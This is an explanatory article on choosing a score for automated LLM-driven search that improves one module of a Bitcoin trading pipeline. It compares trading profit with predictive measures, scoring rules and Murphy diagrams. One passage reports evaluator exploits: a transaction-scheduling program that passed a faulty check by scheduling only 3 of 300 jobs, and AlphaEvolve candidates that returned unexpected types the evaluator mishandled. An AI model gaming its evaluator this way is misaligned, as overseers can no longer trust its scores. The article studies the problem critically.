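# Choosing a fitness signal for one module in a fixed pipeline: trading profit and measures of predictive quality

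## Modules, trading rules and fitness signals

A fitness signal is the score an automated search uses to keep or discard candidates. Choosing one is fairly easy when the search works on everything its owner cares about, such as the length of a delivery route. It is harder when the search changes only one module, a replaceable part of a larger system, and leaves the rest unchanged. In automated trading, for example, one module forecasts prices, another turns the forecasts into trades, and the owner wants to make money. A search for a better forecaster could score each candidate by the profit of the whole system, which is an end-to-end metric, or by a proxy metric that compares the forecasts with actual prices and requires no trading. The two scores can rank the same candidates differently, so the choice affects which forecaster the search selects.

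### From prices to profit

The system in *MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026) trades Bitcoin against the US dollar in a simulator. Its input is a table with one row per minute, giving the opening, highest, lowest and closing price and the volume traded. A short program turns this table into features, numbers that may help predict the price. The original system had three features, each an average of recent one-minute returns that gives the latest minutes more weight. (A return is a price change as a fraction of the starting price, so a move from $60,000 to $60,060 is a return of 0.1%.) A ridge regression, a linear formula fitted with a penalty on large coefficients, then combines the features into forecasts of the return over the coming minutes.

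The downstream rule is the fixed logic that turns forecasts into trades, and it has two stages. The first stage sets a target position, the dollar amount of Bitcoin the system should hold. For a purchase, the rule subtracts a threshold for trading fees from the forecast, divides the result by the forecasts' standard deviation and multiplies by a sizing factor. If the forecast is too weak to justify a move in either direction, the rule leaves the position unchanged. The second stage places a limit order, an instruction to trade only at a stated price or better. It prices a buy order slightly below the mid price, which is halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell. The simulator fills the order if the market falls below the order's price within the minute. Otherwise it cancels the order, and the rule issues a new one.

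The downstream constants are the numbers in this rule, including the sizing factor, the fee threshold, a $200,000 position cap and the order's distance from the mid price. Kvasiuk and colleagues describe them as implicitly tuned to the original forecaster.

Profit comes last. For each minute the simulator computes

profit = q·Δm − (p − m)·Δq − 0.00015·m·|Δq| − I

where q is the amount of Bitcoin held after any trade, m the mid price, Δm its change over the minute, p the price of the order, Δq the amount bought (negative for a sale) and I the cost of market impact. Suppose the system holds nothing, the mid price is $60,000, and an order for 0.1 Bitcoin fills at $59,994. The price then rises by $50. The position gains $5.00, the favourable purchase price adds $0.60, and the fee takes $0.90, which leaves $4.70. Market impact is the tendency of a trader's own orders to push the price the wrong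 way. The simulator's formula puts it at about 16 cents for this order if no earlier trades weigh on the price. An order four times as large would quadruple the other three amounts and multiply the impact cost by eight, so profit does not grow without limit as positions grow.

Dollar profit depends heavily on position size. The Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe developed in 1966, corrects for this by dividing the average return in excess of a risk-free investment by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy with an average daily excess return of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 1% has a daily ratio of 0.1. Multiplying by the square root of 252, the usual number of stock trading days in a year, gives an annual ratio of about 1.6. Doubling every position doubles both the average and the standard deviation, so the ratio stays the same before costs.

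All of these figures also depend on the period they cover. Kvasiuk and colleagues split their data by date. They fitted the regression's coefficients on training data from 2022 and 2023, scored every candidate on validation data from 2024, and kept test data from January to early October 2025 out of the search. The test data are necessary because the highest validation score among hundreds of candidates is partly due to luck.

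In the search most relevant here, the language models could rewrite only the program that computes the features. The regression's form and the downstream trading rule's logic and constants stayed fixed, but the system refitted the regression coefficients for each candidate. The module is therefore the forecaster, which the search improves through its inputs. Other runs in the same work fixed the forecaster and searched over the trading code, scoring candidates by profit after fees and market impact.

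### Propose, score, select, repeat

The search belongs to a family of methods that goes back to FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains how AlphaEvolve works. The system keeps a population of programs. A language model receives some of the better ones and proposes altered versions. An evaluator, usually code that the user supplies, runs and scores each new program. The higher-scoring programs stay in the population and are used in the next round of proposals. This cycle often repeats thousands of times.

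According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), earlier systems by default produce each candidate in a single request to the model, without letting it run any code. AgenticEvolve instead uses an agent that runs experiments between formal evaluations. MadEvolve stays close to the original design. Markers in the source code show which part the language model may change, and that part excludes the simulator and the profit accounting.

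In this loop, the user expresses what they want through the prompt and the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues found that expert advice in the prompt almost always improved the results, but selection depends only on the evaluator. Programs that score well therefore stay, whatever the reason for their score, while those that score poorly tend to drop out even if they fit the spirit of the prompt.

Sometimes the reason is a fault in the evaluator. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) audited the winners of searches on several tasks, including scheduling 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The best program scheduled only 3 of the 300, but the evaluator accepted it and scored it at five times the baseline. Selection then spread the trick, and in the worst run the 69 top-ranked distinct programs all used it. In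 *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe similar behaviour that mathematicians met when using AlphaEvolve. Although the user supplies the evaluation function and the system cannot modify it, some candidates raised their score by returning an unexpected type of value that the function mishandled.

The choice of score also matters when nothing is broken. One problem in Georgiev and colleagues is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The obvious score, the number of touching cylinders, gives no credit for a near miss. A score computed from the distances between the cylinders made the search faster and more successful, although the goal was the same.

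Evolution in particular does not account for all of this. Oved and colleagues also compared evolutionary search with asking a model for many independent programs and keeping the best. With equal spending on tokens, the units of text that models process, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. The simpler method relies on the score just as much, so changing the search method would not remove the problem of choosing a score.

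A bug-free trading simulator can still give a misleading score for a forecaster, because the profit it reports depends on both the forecaster and the downstream trading rule. This is true even when the profit is exactly what the system would have earned under the simulator's assumptions.

### What earlier searches used as a score

Evolutionary search was used in finance long before language models, and its early users also had to choose a fitness signal. Allen and Karjalainen (1999), in *Using genetic algorithms to find technical trading rules*, evolved complete rules for when to hold US stocks and when to stay out of them. Their data were daily values of the S&P 500 between 1928 and 1995. In periods outside the data used for the search, the evolved rules did not consistently beat holding the index, net of trading costs. Excess return was a natural fitness signal because each candidate was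 a whole trading rule, with no separate downstream rule affecting its profit.

The investment firm First Quadrant searched for something narrower. *Nerds on Wall Street* (Leinweber and Aronson, 2009) describes this work, which followed David Leinweber's arrival at the firm in 1992. Each candidate forecasting model consisted of what it predicted, the form of the model, and the input variables with their transformations. According to a note in the book, the first two were fixed and the search could change only the variables. This is close to MadEvolve, where the features vary and the regression keeps its form.

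The book's section *Fitness Functions for Forecasting Models* presents financial return as the obvious fitness measure, and risk-adjusted measures such as the Sharpe ratio as better for more complex strategies. It then explains that neither works well when several models feed one strategy, because there may be no sensible way to calculate the return from a single model. A statistical measure is appropriate in that case, commonly the information coefficient, which is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes.

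The book warns that this choice is risky because correlations and measures based on squared error can fail to show whether a forecast had the right direction. Suppose the market rises by 1%. Forecasts of +3% and −1% are both wrong by two percentage points, so they have the same squared error, but a trader who followed the first made money and a trader who followed the second lost it.

This early argument and the Bitcoin work both support statistical fitness, but for slightly different reasons. At First Quadrant, many models shared one result, so it was hard to attribute that result to any one model. In MadEvolve, a single forecaster feeds a single rule, and the simulator can easily compute a profit for every candidate. Kvasiuk and colleagues rejected profit as the score for features because, with the execution logic fixed, it mostly reflects how the forecasts interact with the existing position-sizing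 constants. They scored candidates on a weighted mix of rank correlation, out-of-sample R-squared (the share by which forecasts cut squared error against a simple benchmark) and the day-to-day stability of the correlation.

A good statistical score did not guarantee profit at First Quadrant either. Leinweber and Aronson write that the search produced better models by their chosen criteria, but that the models later made money in some countries and not in others. They suggest structural changes in the markets as a possible reason.

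Current work on stock prediction commonly reports both kinds of measure. *QuantaAlpha* (2026), which uses language models to search for predictive formulas, separates predictive power from strategy-level performance. *Lineage-Aware Search Control for LLM-Based Evolutionary Factor Mining* (2026) does much the same and runs every method through one trading rule, which holds the 50 top-ranked stocks and replaces a few each day. Sharing a rule makes the comparison more even. Because this rule uses the ranking of the stocks, doubling every forecast would not change the trades. The size of the forecasts does matter under the Bitcoin rule, which compares each forecast with a fee threshold.

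### Three questions behind one profit figure

Suppose a search has produced a new forecaster, and the system's profit with it differs from the profit with the old one. Someone reading that figure could want to know any of three things:

1. **Predictive quality.** Do the new forecasts tell more about future returns than the old ones did?
2. **Present profit.** Does the system earn more with the new forecaster while every downstream constant stays as it is?
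3. **Retuned profit.** Would the system earn more if someone chose the constants afresh to suit the new forecaster?

The right fitness signal depends on how the module will be used. A trading desk that must install the new module immediately, without changing anything else, needs to know present profit, which the simulator measures directly. A researcher building a library of features for several systems cares about predictive quality, because the choice of features should not depend on any one system's constants. A firm that recalibrates its trading rule with every new model should look at retuned profit.

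The answers can also differ. A new forecaster whose every forecast is exactly twice the old one contains no new information, yet more of its forecasts clear the fee threshold, so the system trades differently and present profit changes. A forecaster can also predict better and earn less, because constants that suited the old forecasts now produce positions of the wrong size. A real gain in prediction can add no profit even after retuning, for instance if it is too small to cover the fees or if the predicted move is over before the order fills. In the Bitcoin experiment, one evolved forecaster predicted better than the original on the test data. It earned less than the original with the old constants, but more after both were retuned.

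Retuning both forecasters made the comparison fairer. The old constants are rarely the best even for the old forecaster, so retuning them would probably raise its profit too. Comparing a retuned new forecaster with an untuned old one would credit the new module with gains that came from the tuning.

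## How the constants of a trading rule enter measured profit

Present profit and retuned profit are values of the same function at different constants. Let V(m, c) be the profit of the whole system with module m and downstream constants c, in a given simulator and over a given period. Let V\*(m) be the highest profit that any permitted choice of constants achieves with that module. Then

V(m, c) = V\*(m) − L(m, c)

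where L(m, c) is the profit lost by using c instead of the constants that suit m best. The loss is zero when c is a best choice for m and positive otherwise.

This split is true by definition, and it becomes useful when two modules run under the same constants. For a new module n and an old module o,

V(n, c) − V(o, c) = [V\*(n) − V\*(o)] − [L(n, c) − L(o, c)].

A search that scores candidates by profit measures the left-hand side. On the right, the first bracket is the new module's advantage when each module has its own best constants. The second is the extra loss because the constants c fit the new module less well. If someone tuned c to the old module, L(o, c) is close to zero, while L(n, c) may be large. If the extra loss exceeds the advantage, the new module earns less than the old one, even though it would earn more if each had its own best constants.

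The value of V\* depends on which constants the owner may change. When Kvasiuk and colleagues retuned the Bitcoin system, they adjusted eight constants and left the position cap fixed. A different choice of constants to adjust could give a different V\* for the same forecaster.

### A reversal in numbers

A simple trading rule shows how this happens. When the forecast is f, the rule holds k·f dollars of an asset, and its costs grow with the square of the position. Let ρ be the correlation between forecasts and returns, s the forecast scale, σ the standard deviation of returns and λ a number that sets the level of costs. If forecasts and returns both average zero, the average profit is

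V = kρσs − ½λk²s².

The first term is the average gain from the positions, and the second is the average cost. The best sizing constant is k\* = ρσ/(λs). Substituting it gives

V\* = ρ²σ²/(2λ) and L = ½λs²(k − k\*)².

The potential profit V\* depends on the forecaster only through its correlation with returns. The forecast scale appears in the loss alone.

Now set σ and λ to 1. The old forecaster has a correlation of 0.1 and a scale of 0.1, so its best k is 1. The new forecaster has twice the correlation, but its forecasts are also twice as large as the returns justify. Its scale is 0.4 and its best k is 0.5. The average profits, in thousandths, are:

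| Forecaster | k = 1 (best for the old) | k = 0.5 (best for the new) |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 5.00 | 3.75 |
| New | 0.00 | 20.00 |

The old forecaster earns more with k = 1, and the new one earns more with k = 0.5. The new forecaster's V\* is 15 higher, but keeping the old constant, k = 1, lowers its profit by 20, so it earns 5 less than the old forecaster. More data would not correct this ranking, because these are long-run averages with no sampling error.

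### Why this is an interaction

Strictly, this problem is an interaction, though people often call it confounding. Confounding occurs when two possible causes change together, so that a comparison cannot separate their effects, as when a researcher tests the new forecaster with new constants and the old forecaster with old ones. In a search with a fixed downstream rule, every candidate runs with the same constants, so the change of module causes the whole difference in profit. The simulator measures that difference correctly.

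An interaction means that the effect of changing one thing depends on the level of another. In the table, replacing the old forecaster changes profit by −5 when k is 1 and by +16.25 when k is 0.5. Because this difference changes sign, the order of the two forecasters reverses. Many interactions change the size of a difference but not its sign, which leaves the order the same. For example, if a different constant doubled the profit of every forecaster, the gaps between them would also double.

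The two problems have different remedies. The usual remedy for confounding is to hold the other variable constant, and a search with a fixed rule already does that. The researcher still has to choose whether to compare modules under the installed constants, the best constants for each module, or a range of constants. The looser use of "confounding" does describe a real mistake, that of treating a difference in profit as a difference in predictive quality.

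Kvasiuk and colleagues also see an opportunity in the interactions between components. They argue that a forecast may look bad in isolation but be excellent with the right execution algorithm, and that a search that improves each component separately would miss the combination. This was one of their reasons for also evolving the forecaster and the trading code together.

### The Bitcoin rule step by step

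In symbols, with α for the forecast, σ_α for its standard deviation, A for the sizing factor and f for the fee threshold, the Bitcoin rule computes two possible targets:

long target = A(α − f)/σ_α

short target = A(α + f)/σ_α

The system moves up to the long target if that is above the current position, moves down to the short target if that is below it, and otherwise keeps its position.

The default sizing factor is $10,000, so each standard deviation by which a forecast exceeds the threshold adds $10,000 to the target. The threshold is the 0.015% trading fee minus the order's distance from the mid price, which is 0.01% by default, with a minimum of 0.005%. With the default settings, f is therefore 0.00005, or $3 when Bitcoin costs $60,000.

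Dividing through by σ_α gives a long target of A(z − f/σ_α), where z is the forecast measured in its own standard deviations. Doubling every forecast leaves z unchanged and halves f/σ_α, so the orders change only because of the fee threshold.

In the experiment the change in scale was much larger than a doubling:

| | Old forecaster | New forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast scale | 0.0000322 | 0.000156 |
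| The same at a price of $60,000 | $1.93 | $9.36 |
| Fee threshold in standard deviations | 1.55 | 0.32 |
| Share of minutes with an order, if no position is held | 12% | 75% |
| Target for a forecast of two standard deviations | about $4,500 | about $16,800 |

The forecast scales come from Kvasiuk and colleagues, and the other rows are calculated from the simplified code they published. The calculation assumes normally distributed forecasts with a mean of zero, so the percentages are not trading frequencies from the experiment. They apply only when the system holds no position. Once it holds one, another part of the code trims it slightly even if the forecast would not trigger a trade.

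When the system holds a position, the threshold still separates the forecasts that lead to buying from those that lead to selling. The gap between the two groups is 2f, which is 3.1 standard deviations for the old forecaster and only 0.64 for the new one. Ordinary fluctuations in the new forecasts are therefore much more likely to make the system buy and then sell again, paying a fee each time. The trades are also larger. In the two-standard-deviation case, the order is almost four times as large, which makes its market-impact cost about seven times as high.

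Whether a threshold of 0.32 standard deviations is too low depends on how closely the forecasts match average returns. If a forecast of 0.01% precedes an average return of 0.01%, a threshold in units of return is sensible, and a better model's forecasts should exceed it more often. If the forecasts overstate returns, the system pays fees on trades that return less on average than forecast.

Better prediction probably explains only part of the change in forecast scale. The new features roughly doubled out-of-sample R-squared at the ten-minute horizon. If both forecasters were correctly scaled, the new forecasts would be about 1.4 times as large (the square root of two). The actual ratio was 4.8, so at least one forecaster probably had the wrong scale. In a separate search in the same work, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code rewrote the features, and the scale increased by a factor of about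 5.4. Kvasiuk and colleagues concluded that the default sizing and order-placement constants no longer suited those forecasts either.

Several other constants act on the target before the system trades:

- If a weak forecast points against the current position, the system keeps 60% of the position.
- In normal trading, an inventory brake shrinks the target as the holding grows. The reduction is about 2.5% for a holding of $10,000 and 23% for one of $100,000.
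- Old data also shrink the target, which reaches zero when the data are ten minutes late.
- The $200,000 position cap limits the target, and a single order may not exceed a fifth of the cap.

These constants also interact. With a sizing factor of $10,000, it takes a forecast of about 20 standard deviations to reach the cap, so the cap hardly ever matters. With a factor of $50,000, a little over four standard deviations is enough.

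The last step sets the order's price. With the default offset, a buy order fills only if the price dips by 0.01%. A typical forecast from the old module is about a third of that distance, and one from the new module is about one and a half times as large. If the new module correctly predicts an immediate rise, the price moves away from the order and the system misses the trade.

When Kvasiuk and colleagues retuned the offset, the best value fell from 0.18% for the old forecaster to 0.0001% for the new one. They suggest that the new forecasts are stronger but lose their value quickly, which makes a fast fill more important than a good price. In the published code, this change also raises the fee threshold for the new forecaster to 0.000149, or 0.96 standard deviations, because an order near the mid price recovers almost none of the fee. Under the same assumptions as before, a system with no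 position would then place an order in about a third of all minutes instead of three-quarters. A feature search that keeps the default offset cannot make this adjustment.

### Two forecasters with no overall winner

Correcting the scale of the forecasts would not settle every comparison. Suppose an event can occur in four equally likely states of the world, and two forecasters estimate its probability:

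| State | True probability | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.633 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.633 |

Both forecasters are calibrated, meaning the event occurs as often as they forecast. For example, A reports 0.25 in states 1 and 2, where the event occurs in a quarter of cases on average. But A separates the two lower states from the two higher ones, while B separates only the state where the event is least likely from the rest.

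A user can buy a ticket at price t that pays 1 if the event occurs, and does so whenever the forecast exceeds t. At a price of 0.5, a user of A buys in half of all cases and gains an average of 0.25 per purchase, or 0.125 per case. A user of B buys in three-quarters of cases but gains an average of only 0.133 per purchase, or 0.100 per case. At a price of 0.2, the user of A always buys and earns 0.300 per case, while the user of B earns 0.325 by avoiding purchases in state 1, which lose money on average. B is more profitable at prices between 0.1 and 0.4, A is more profitable between 0.4 and 0.75, and the two are equal at 0.4.

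Retuning cannot remove this disagreement. Both forecasters are calibrated, so their users cannot do better with a different cut-off, and the loss L is already zero. The disagreement arises because the forecasters' ranking by V\* changes with the price. Like an exchange's fee, t is part of the user's circumstances here and cannot be tuned. Retuned profit is therefore fairer than profit with inherited constants, but it still measures how useful a forecaster is for only one purpose.

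### When one forecaster is better for everyone

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is at least as good as another for every purpose. He used "experiment" to mean anything that produces an observation whose probabilities depend on the true state. A decision-maker sees the observation and chooses an action, and the loss depends on the action and the state. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every such decision problem, it can achieve any pattern of expected losses that the other can. Blackwell took this definition from earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman.

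He compared it with a condition that does not involve decisions. The condition holds if a fixed procedure, which may add randomness but cannot use the true state, can turn the result of one experiment into a perfect imitation of the other's. The first experiment is then at least as informative, because its user can always carry out the procedure and act on the imitation. Blackwell proved that the converse also holds when there are two possible states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, then extended it to experiments with infinitely many.

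A third forecaster, C, who reports the true probability in each of the four states, is better than both A and B in this sense. Anyone with C's reports can reproduce A's by replacing 0.1 and 0.4 with 0.25, and 0.6 and 0.9 with 0.75. A similar replacement reproduces B's. A's reports can't be converted into B's, or B's into A's, because each forecaster separates states that the other merges.

With two possible outcomes, comparing forecasters on every decision problem reduces to comparing them at every threshold y. For each y, Blackwell's theorem uses the integral from 0 to y of the cumulative distribution of each forecaster's probabilities. In the example, where the event occurs half the time overall, this integral equals the ticket buyer's profit at price y plus y − 0.5. At y = 0.5 it is 0.125 for A and 0.100 for B. At y = 0.2 it is 0 for A and 0.025 for B. Because A's integral is larger at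 one threshold and B's at the other, Blackwell's ordering does not rank either forecaster above the other.

The ordering assumes that people make the best use of whatever they observe, so it applies to V\* and may not hold for profit under a rule with unsuitable constants. Suppose a fourth forecaster has the same information as C but reports half of each probability. Someone who understands this can double the reports and do as well as with C. A fixed rule that buys above 0.5 would never buy, because the highest report is 0.45. It would earn nothing with this forecaster, but 0.100 with the less informative B.

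### Scores as mixtures of decisions

If the ranking depends on the threshold, a general-purpose score has to combine results from different thresholds. Mark Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) shows how common scores do this. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) derives the result from a choice about an umbrella.

If Alice carries her umbrella, her loss is 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, her loss is 4 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. When her probability of rain is x, her expected loss is 2 − x with the umbrella and 4x without it, so she should carry it when x is above 2/5. All probabilities above 2/5 are equally good for this decision because they lead to the same action.

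Alice may not know which decisions she will face. Levinstein therefore averages the losses over all possible thresholds q, with a weight m(q) that reflects how likely a decision with that threshold is and how much depends on it. A forecast of x then receives a penalty of

- ∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq if the event occurs
- ∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq if it does not.

Any choice of weights gives a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe. If the weight is positive at almost every threshold, any other report has a higher expected penalty. Apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper scoring rule can be built this way. According to Pruss (2025), one experiment is at least as good as another in Blackwell's ordering exactly when it does at least as well by the convex functions that correspond to proper scoring rules.

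The familiar scores weight the thresholds differently. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not), weights them all equally. The logarithmic score puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, and the spherical score puts more on those near 0.5. Levinstein argues that the choice of score should depend on the decisions a person expects to face. For a homeowner considering insurance, a 1% chance of fire is very different from a 0.01% chance, but one in a million and one in ten million are practically the same.

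Forecaster A has a better average Brier score than B (0.188 against 0.197, where lower is better), although B is more useful to anyone whose price lies between 0.1 and 0.4. This is because the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and A's advantage above 0.4 is larger than B's advantage below it.

For the ticket buyer, profit at a fixed price puts all the weight on one threshold, so some improvements don't change the score. At a price of 0.5, the fully informed C earns 0.125, the same as A. A search that scored forecasters by this profit would not favor C over A, even though C earns more at a price of 0.2 and would be a better starting point for other uses.

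A trading rule that varies its position size falls in between. In the simple rule with squared costs, each additional dollar of position costs more than the one before, and is worth adding only if the forecast return exceeds that cost. When k = 1 and λ = 1, these costs are spread evenly, and average profit equals half of the mean squared return minus half of the mean squared forecast error. Profit and squared error therefore rank all forecasters in the same order. A different k would break this agreement. The agreement also depends on the form of the costs, and the Bitcoin rule has a fixed fee and a different impact formula.

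### Murphy diagrams

A return forecast is a number and not a probability, so the theory needs an extension before it applies to trading. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, provide one for forecasts of an average. Suppose an investor can pay θ for something that will later be worth y, and invests when the forecast x is above θ. The penalty is

S_θ(x, y) = |y − θ| if θ lies between x and y, and 0 otherwise.

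This penalty is the investor's regret, the shortfall compared with someone who knew y in advance. A score is consistent for the average if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the true average. Under mild conditions, every such score is a weighted mixture of these simple penalties, and equal weights give squared error.

The result explains the warning from *Nerds on Wall Street* about forecasts of +3% and −1% when the market rises by 1%. With no trading cost, the −1% forecast makes the investor miss a gain of one percentage point, while the +3% forecast causes no regret. With a 2% cost, the +3% forecast leads to a loss of one point, which the −1% forecast avoids. Both forecasts are off by two points, and squared error counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it gives them the same penalty. A trader with very low costs mainly needs forecasts that are accurate at thresholds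 near zero, while one who pays fees needs accuracy near the fee in each direction.

Ehm and colleagues propose plotting the average penalty against θ. They call the plot a Murphy diagram because it resembles charts that Allan Murphy published in 1977 for weather forecasts. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster is at least as good under every consistent score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights. For probability forecasts, the area under the curve is half the Brier score. In the example above, the curves of A and B cross at 0.4:

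| Threshold | Average regret with A | Average regret with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| 0.4 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.150 |

A computer can compare the curves exactly on real data by checking a finite list of points, because the curves are straight lines between neighbouring forecast values and outcomes.

Crossing curves seem to be common. In artificial data on ten forecasters who gave probabilities for 21 world events, Ehm and colleagues found that one forecaster dominated another in only three of the 45 pairs. They also compared two surveys of expected US inflation over 129 quarters. Professional forecasters did better at low thresholds and consumers did better at high ones, but the differences were always within the margin of error. When forecasting the probability of a recession in the current quarter, the professionals had a lower curve than a statistical model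 at every threshold, but the difference was clear only at small ones.

A theorem by Holzmann and Eulert, which Ehm and colleagues cite, shows that two forecasters' curves cannot cross if both make ideal use of their information and one knows everything the other knows. The better-informed forecaster is then at least as good under every consistent score. Real forecasts rarely meet these conditions. The coefficients of a regression with 77 features are estimated from limited data, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will be at least as good as a regression with three features at every threshold.

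If the user's costs are known, considering all thresholds is less necessary. Ehm and colleagues agree with the economist Andrew Patton that people who request forecasts should ideally specify the score in advance. They recommend the diagrams for other situations, such as when many people use the forecasts, the costs are unknown or the aim is to develop a general method. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues more generally for linking forecast evaluation to the decisions the forecasts serve, and discusses when a trader who pays transaction costs could exploit predictable stock returns.

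Even with known costs, a Murphy diagram would not reproduce the profit of the Bitcoin system. The diagram treats every forecast as a separate decision, whereas the system carries its position from one minute to the next, some of its orders never fill, and its earlier trades affect the cost of later ones. The diagram can show at which thresholds one forecaster is more useful than another, but measuring how these factors affect profit requires a simulation.

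## The Bitcoin experiment: one forecaster before and after retuning

Kvasiuk and colleagues report simulator results for both present profit and retuned profit for the original and evolved forecasters. These results show how far the two measures can disagree in practice.

### The search for better features

The search tested 775 candidate programs in 125 rounds over about 8.5 hours, and the best one appeared in round 100. Language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the candidates. For each one, the evaluator computed the features, refitted the ridge regression and scored its forecasts on the 2024 validation data. The regression forecast 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes ahead, and the score used the R-squared of the ten-minute forecast. Each evaluation took about five seconds because it did not simulate trading.

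Kvasiuk and colleagues called profit "not a viable fitness signal" for this search because of the fixed trading rule. The figures below only partly support this claim.

The winning program computes 77 features, including returns over many time spans, volatility ratios, volume and order-flow measures, the shape of each minute's price range and the time of day. Many overlap. For example, variants of MACD, a popular momentum indicator, have an average absolute correlation of 0.91 with one another. Kvasiuk and colleagues think the search kept such near-duplicates because the ridge penalty makes them fairly harmless.

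| | Old, 2024 | New, 2024 | Old, 2025 test | New, 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean daily rank IC | 0.074 | 0.110 | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| R-squared at ten minutes | 0.0021 | 0.0043 | 0.0017 | 0.0034 |

Both improvements carried over to the test data. They are small in absolute terms, since an R-squared of 0.0034 means the forecasts remove 0.34% of the squared error. R-squared values of this size are normal for forecasts of returns over a few minutes.

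### Profits with old and new constants

Kvasiuk and colleagues then connected each forecaster to the original trading rule and retuned eight constants with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings. Optuna tried 30 random combinations, followed by 90 that it drew mainly from regions where earlier trials had done well. It kept the combination with the highest profit in 2024. Both forecasters had the same number of trials and the same permitted ranges, and the test data stayed out of the tuning. The profits, after fees and market impact, were:

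| | Old forecaster | New forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, default constants | $82,615 | $206,898 |
| 2024, retuned constants | $225,180 | $730,783 |
| 2025 test, default constants | $46,791 | $27,842 |
| 2025 test, retuned constants | $103,089 | $159,967 |

On the test data, the new forecaster earned $18,949 less than the old one with the default constants and $56,878 more after retuning. The default constants cost the new forecaster about $132,000 and the old one about $56,000. The difference of about $76,000 exceeded the new forecaster's advantage. These losses are estimates of L in the earlier formula, because the best constants for 2024 may not be the best for 2025.

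The default constants did not suit the old forecaster very well either. Retuning them more than doubled its test profit, so calling the defaults "implicitly tuned" to it is only loosely right. If the old forecaster had not been retuned for the comparison, the new features would have seemed to add $113,000 to test profit, about twice the actual difference.

A search could also retune the constants for every candidate. The first version of MadEvolve, which Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) built for cosmology, used an inner loop to tune each new program's numerical parameters. Kvasiuk and colleagues left this loop out of the trading version. They feared that fitting every candidate's parameters to the 2024 data would make it easier to select programs that had merely fitted noise. They also noted that profit changes in jumps as orders fill or fail to fill, which rules out the gradient methods that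 worked in cosmology.

### Which constants moved

| Constant | Default | Permitted range | Best for old | Best for new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizing factor | $10,000 | $500 to $50,000 | $49,816 | $26,436 |
| Largest order, as a share of the position cap | 20% | 1% to 50% | 49.3% | 48.8% |
| Smallest order | $0 | $0 to $5,000 | $751 | $382 |
| Strength of the inventory brake | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.431 | 0.071 |
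| Share of a position kept when a weak forecast opposes it | 60% | 0% to 100% | 35.5% | 29.5% |
| Distance from the mid price, normal orders | 0.01% | 0.0001% to 1% | 0.18% | 0.0001% |
| Distance from the mid price, orders that reduce risk | 0.003% | 0.0001% to 1% | 0.013% | 0.11% |
| Age of data at which the target reaches zero | 10 min | 2 to 60 min | 57.9 min | 38.4 min |

The distance of normal orders from the mid price differs most, by a factor of about 1,800. At a price of $60,000, the retuned system with the old forecaster places its buy orders $108 below the mid price, so they fill only if the price drops sharply within a minute. If the price then recovers, the discount is worth about twelve times the trading fee. Much of this system's profit may therefore come from buying sudden dips and selling sudden spikes, with the forecast contributing less.

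This would also help explain the old forecaster's large sizing factor, since a system whose orders rarely fill has to trade large amounts to earn much. Kvasiuk and colleagues suggest that larger positions compensate for the weaker forecasts, and both explanations could be true.

With the new forecaster, the system places its orders six cents from the mid price and almost switches off the inventory brake. Kvasiuk and colleagues take the weaker brake as a sign that stronger forecasts justify keeping large positions. The sizing factor rose less with the new forecaster than with the old one, which is unsurprising because the new forecasts exceed the fee threshold more often.

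Some values probably mean little. The age of the data matters only when data arrive late. The largest order was near the top of its range for both forecasters, but a wider range would not have helped, because the published code separately limits every order to $100,000, half the position cap. The old forecaster's sizing factor is a more serious concern because it stopped just below its $50,000 maximum. A wider range might have raised that forecaster's retuned profit and narrowed the gap between the two.

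### A second search with Claude Code

In a separate experiment, Claude Code searched for features on the same data for 200 rounds, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model. The score was R-squared alone. The evaluator kept at most ten features from each proposal. It took those most correlated with the ten-minute return first and skipped any whose correlation with an already chosen feature was 0.85 or more. The winning program proposed 23 features, and the evaluator kept ten. These raised R-squared on the test data from 0.0017 to 0.0091 and the ordinary correlation between forecasts and returns from 0.064 to 0.097.

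The profits reversed again, by a wider margin. With the default constants, the system lost $27,191 over the test period, compared with a profit of $46,791 with the old forecaster. After retuning, it made $235,419, compared with $103,089 with the old forecaster.

The published correlations also make it possible to estimate which forecaster had the wrong scale. If forecasts and returns both average about zero, then

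R² = 2ρx − x²

where ρ is their correlation and x is the forecast scale divided by the standard deviation of returns. For a given correlation, R-squared is highest when x equals ρ, and its value there is ρ². In 2024 the old forecaster had a correlation of 0.077, enough for an R-squared of 0.0059, but it reached only 0.0021. Solving the equation gives x = 0.015, so the forecasts were about a fifth of the size that the data justified. (The equation has a second solution, but it would imply that Bitcoin's price hardly moved.) The same calculation for Claude Code's forecaster gives x = 0.082. That is 5.4 times as large, which matches the increase in scale that Kvasiuk and colleagues report.

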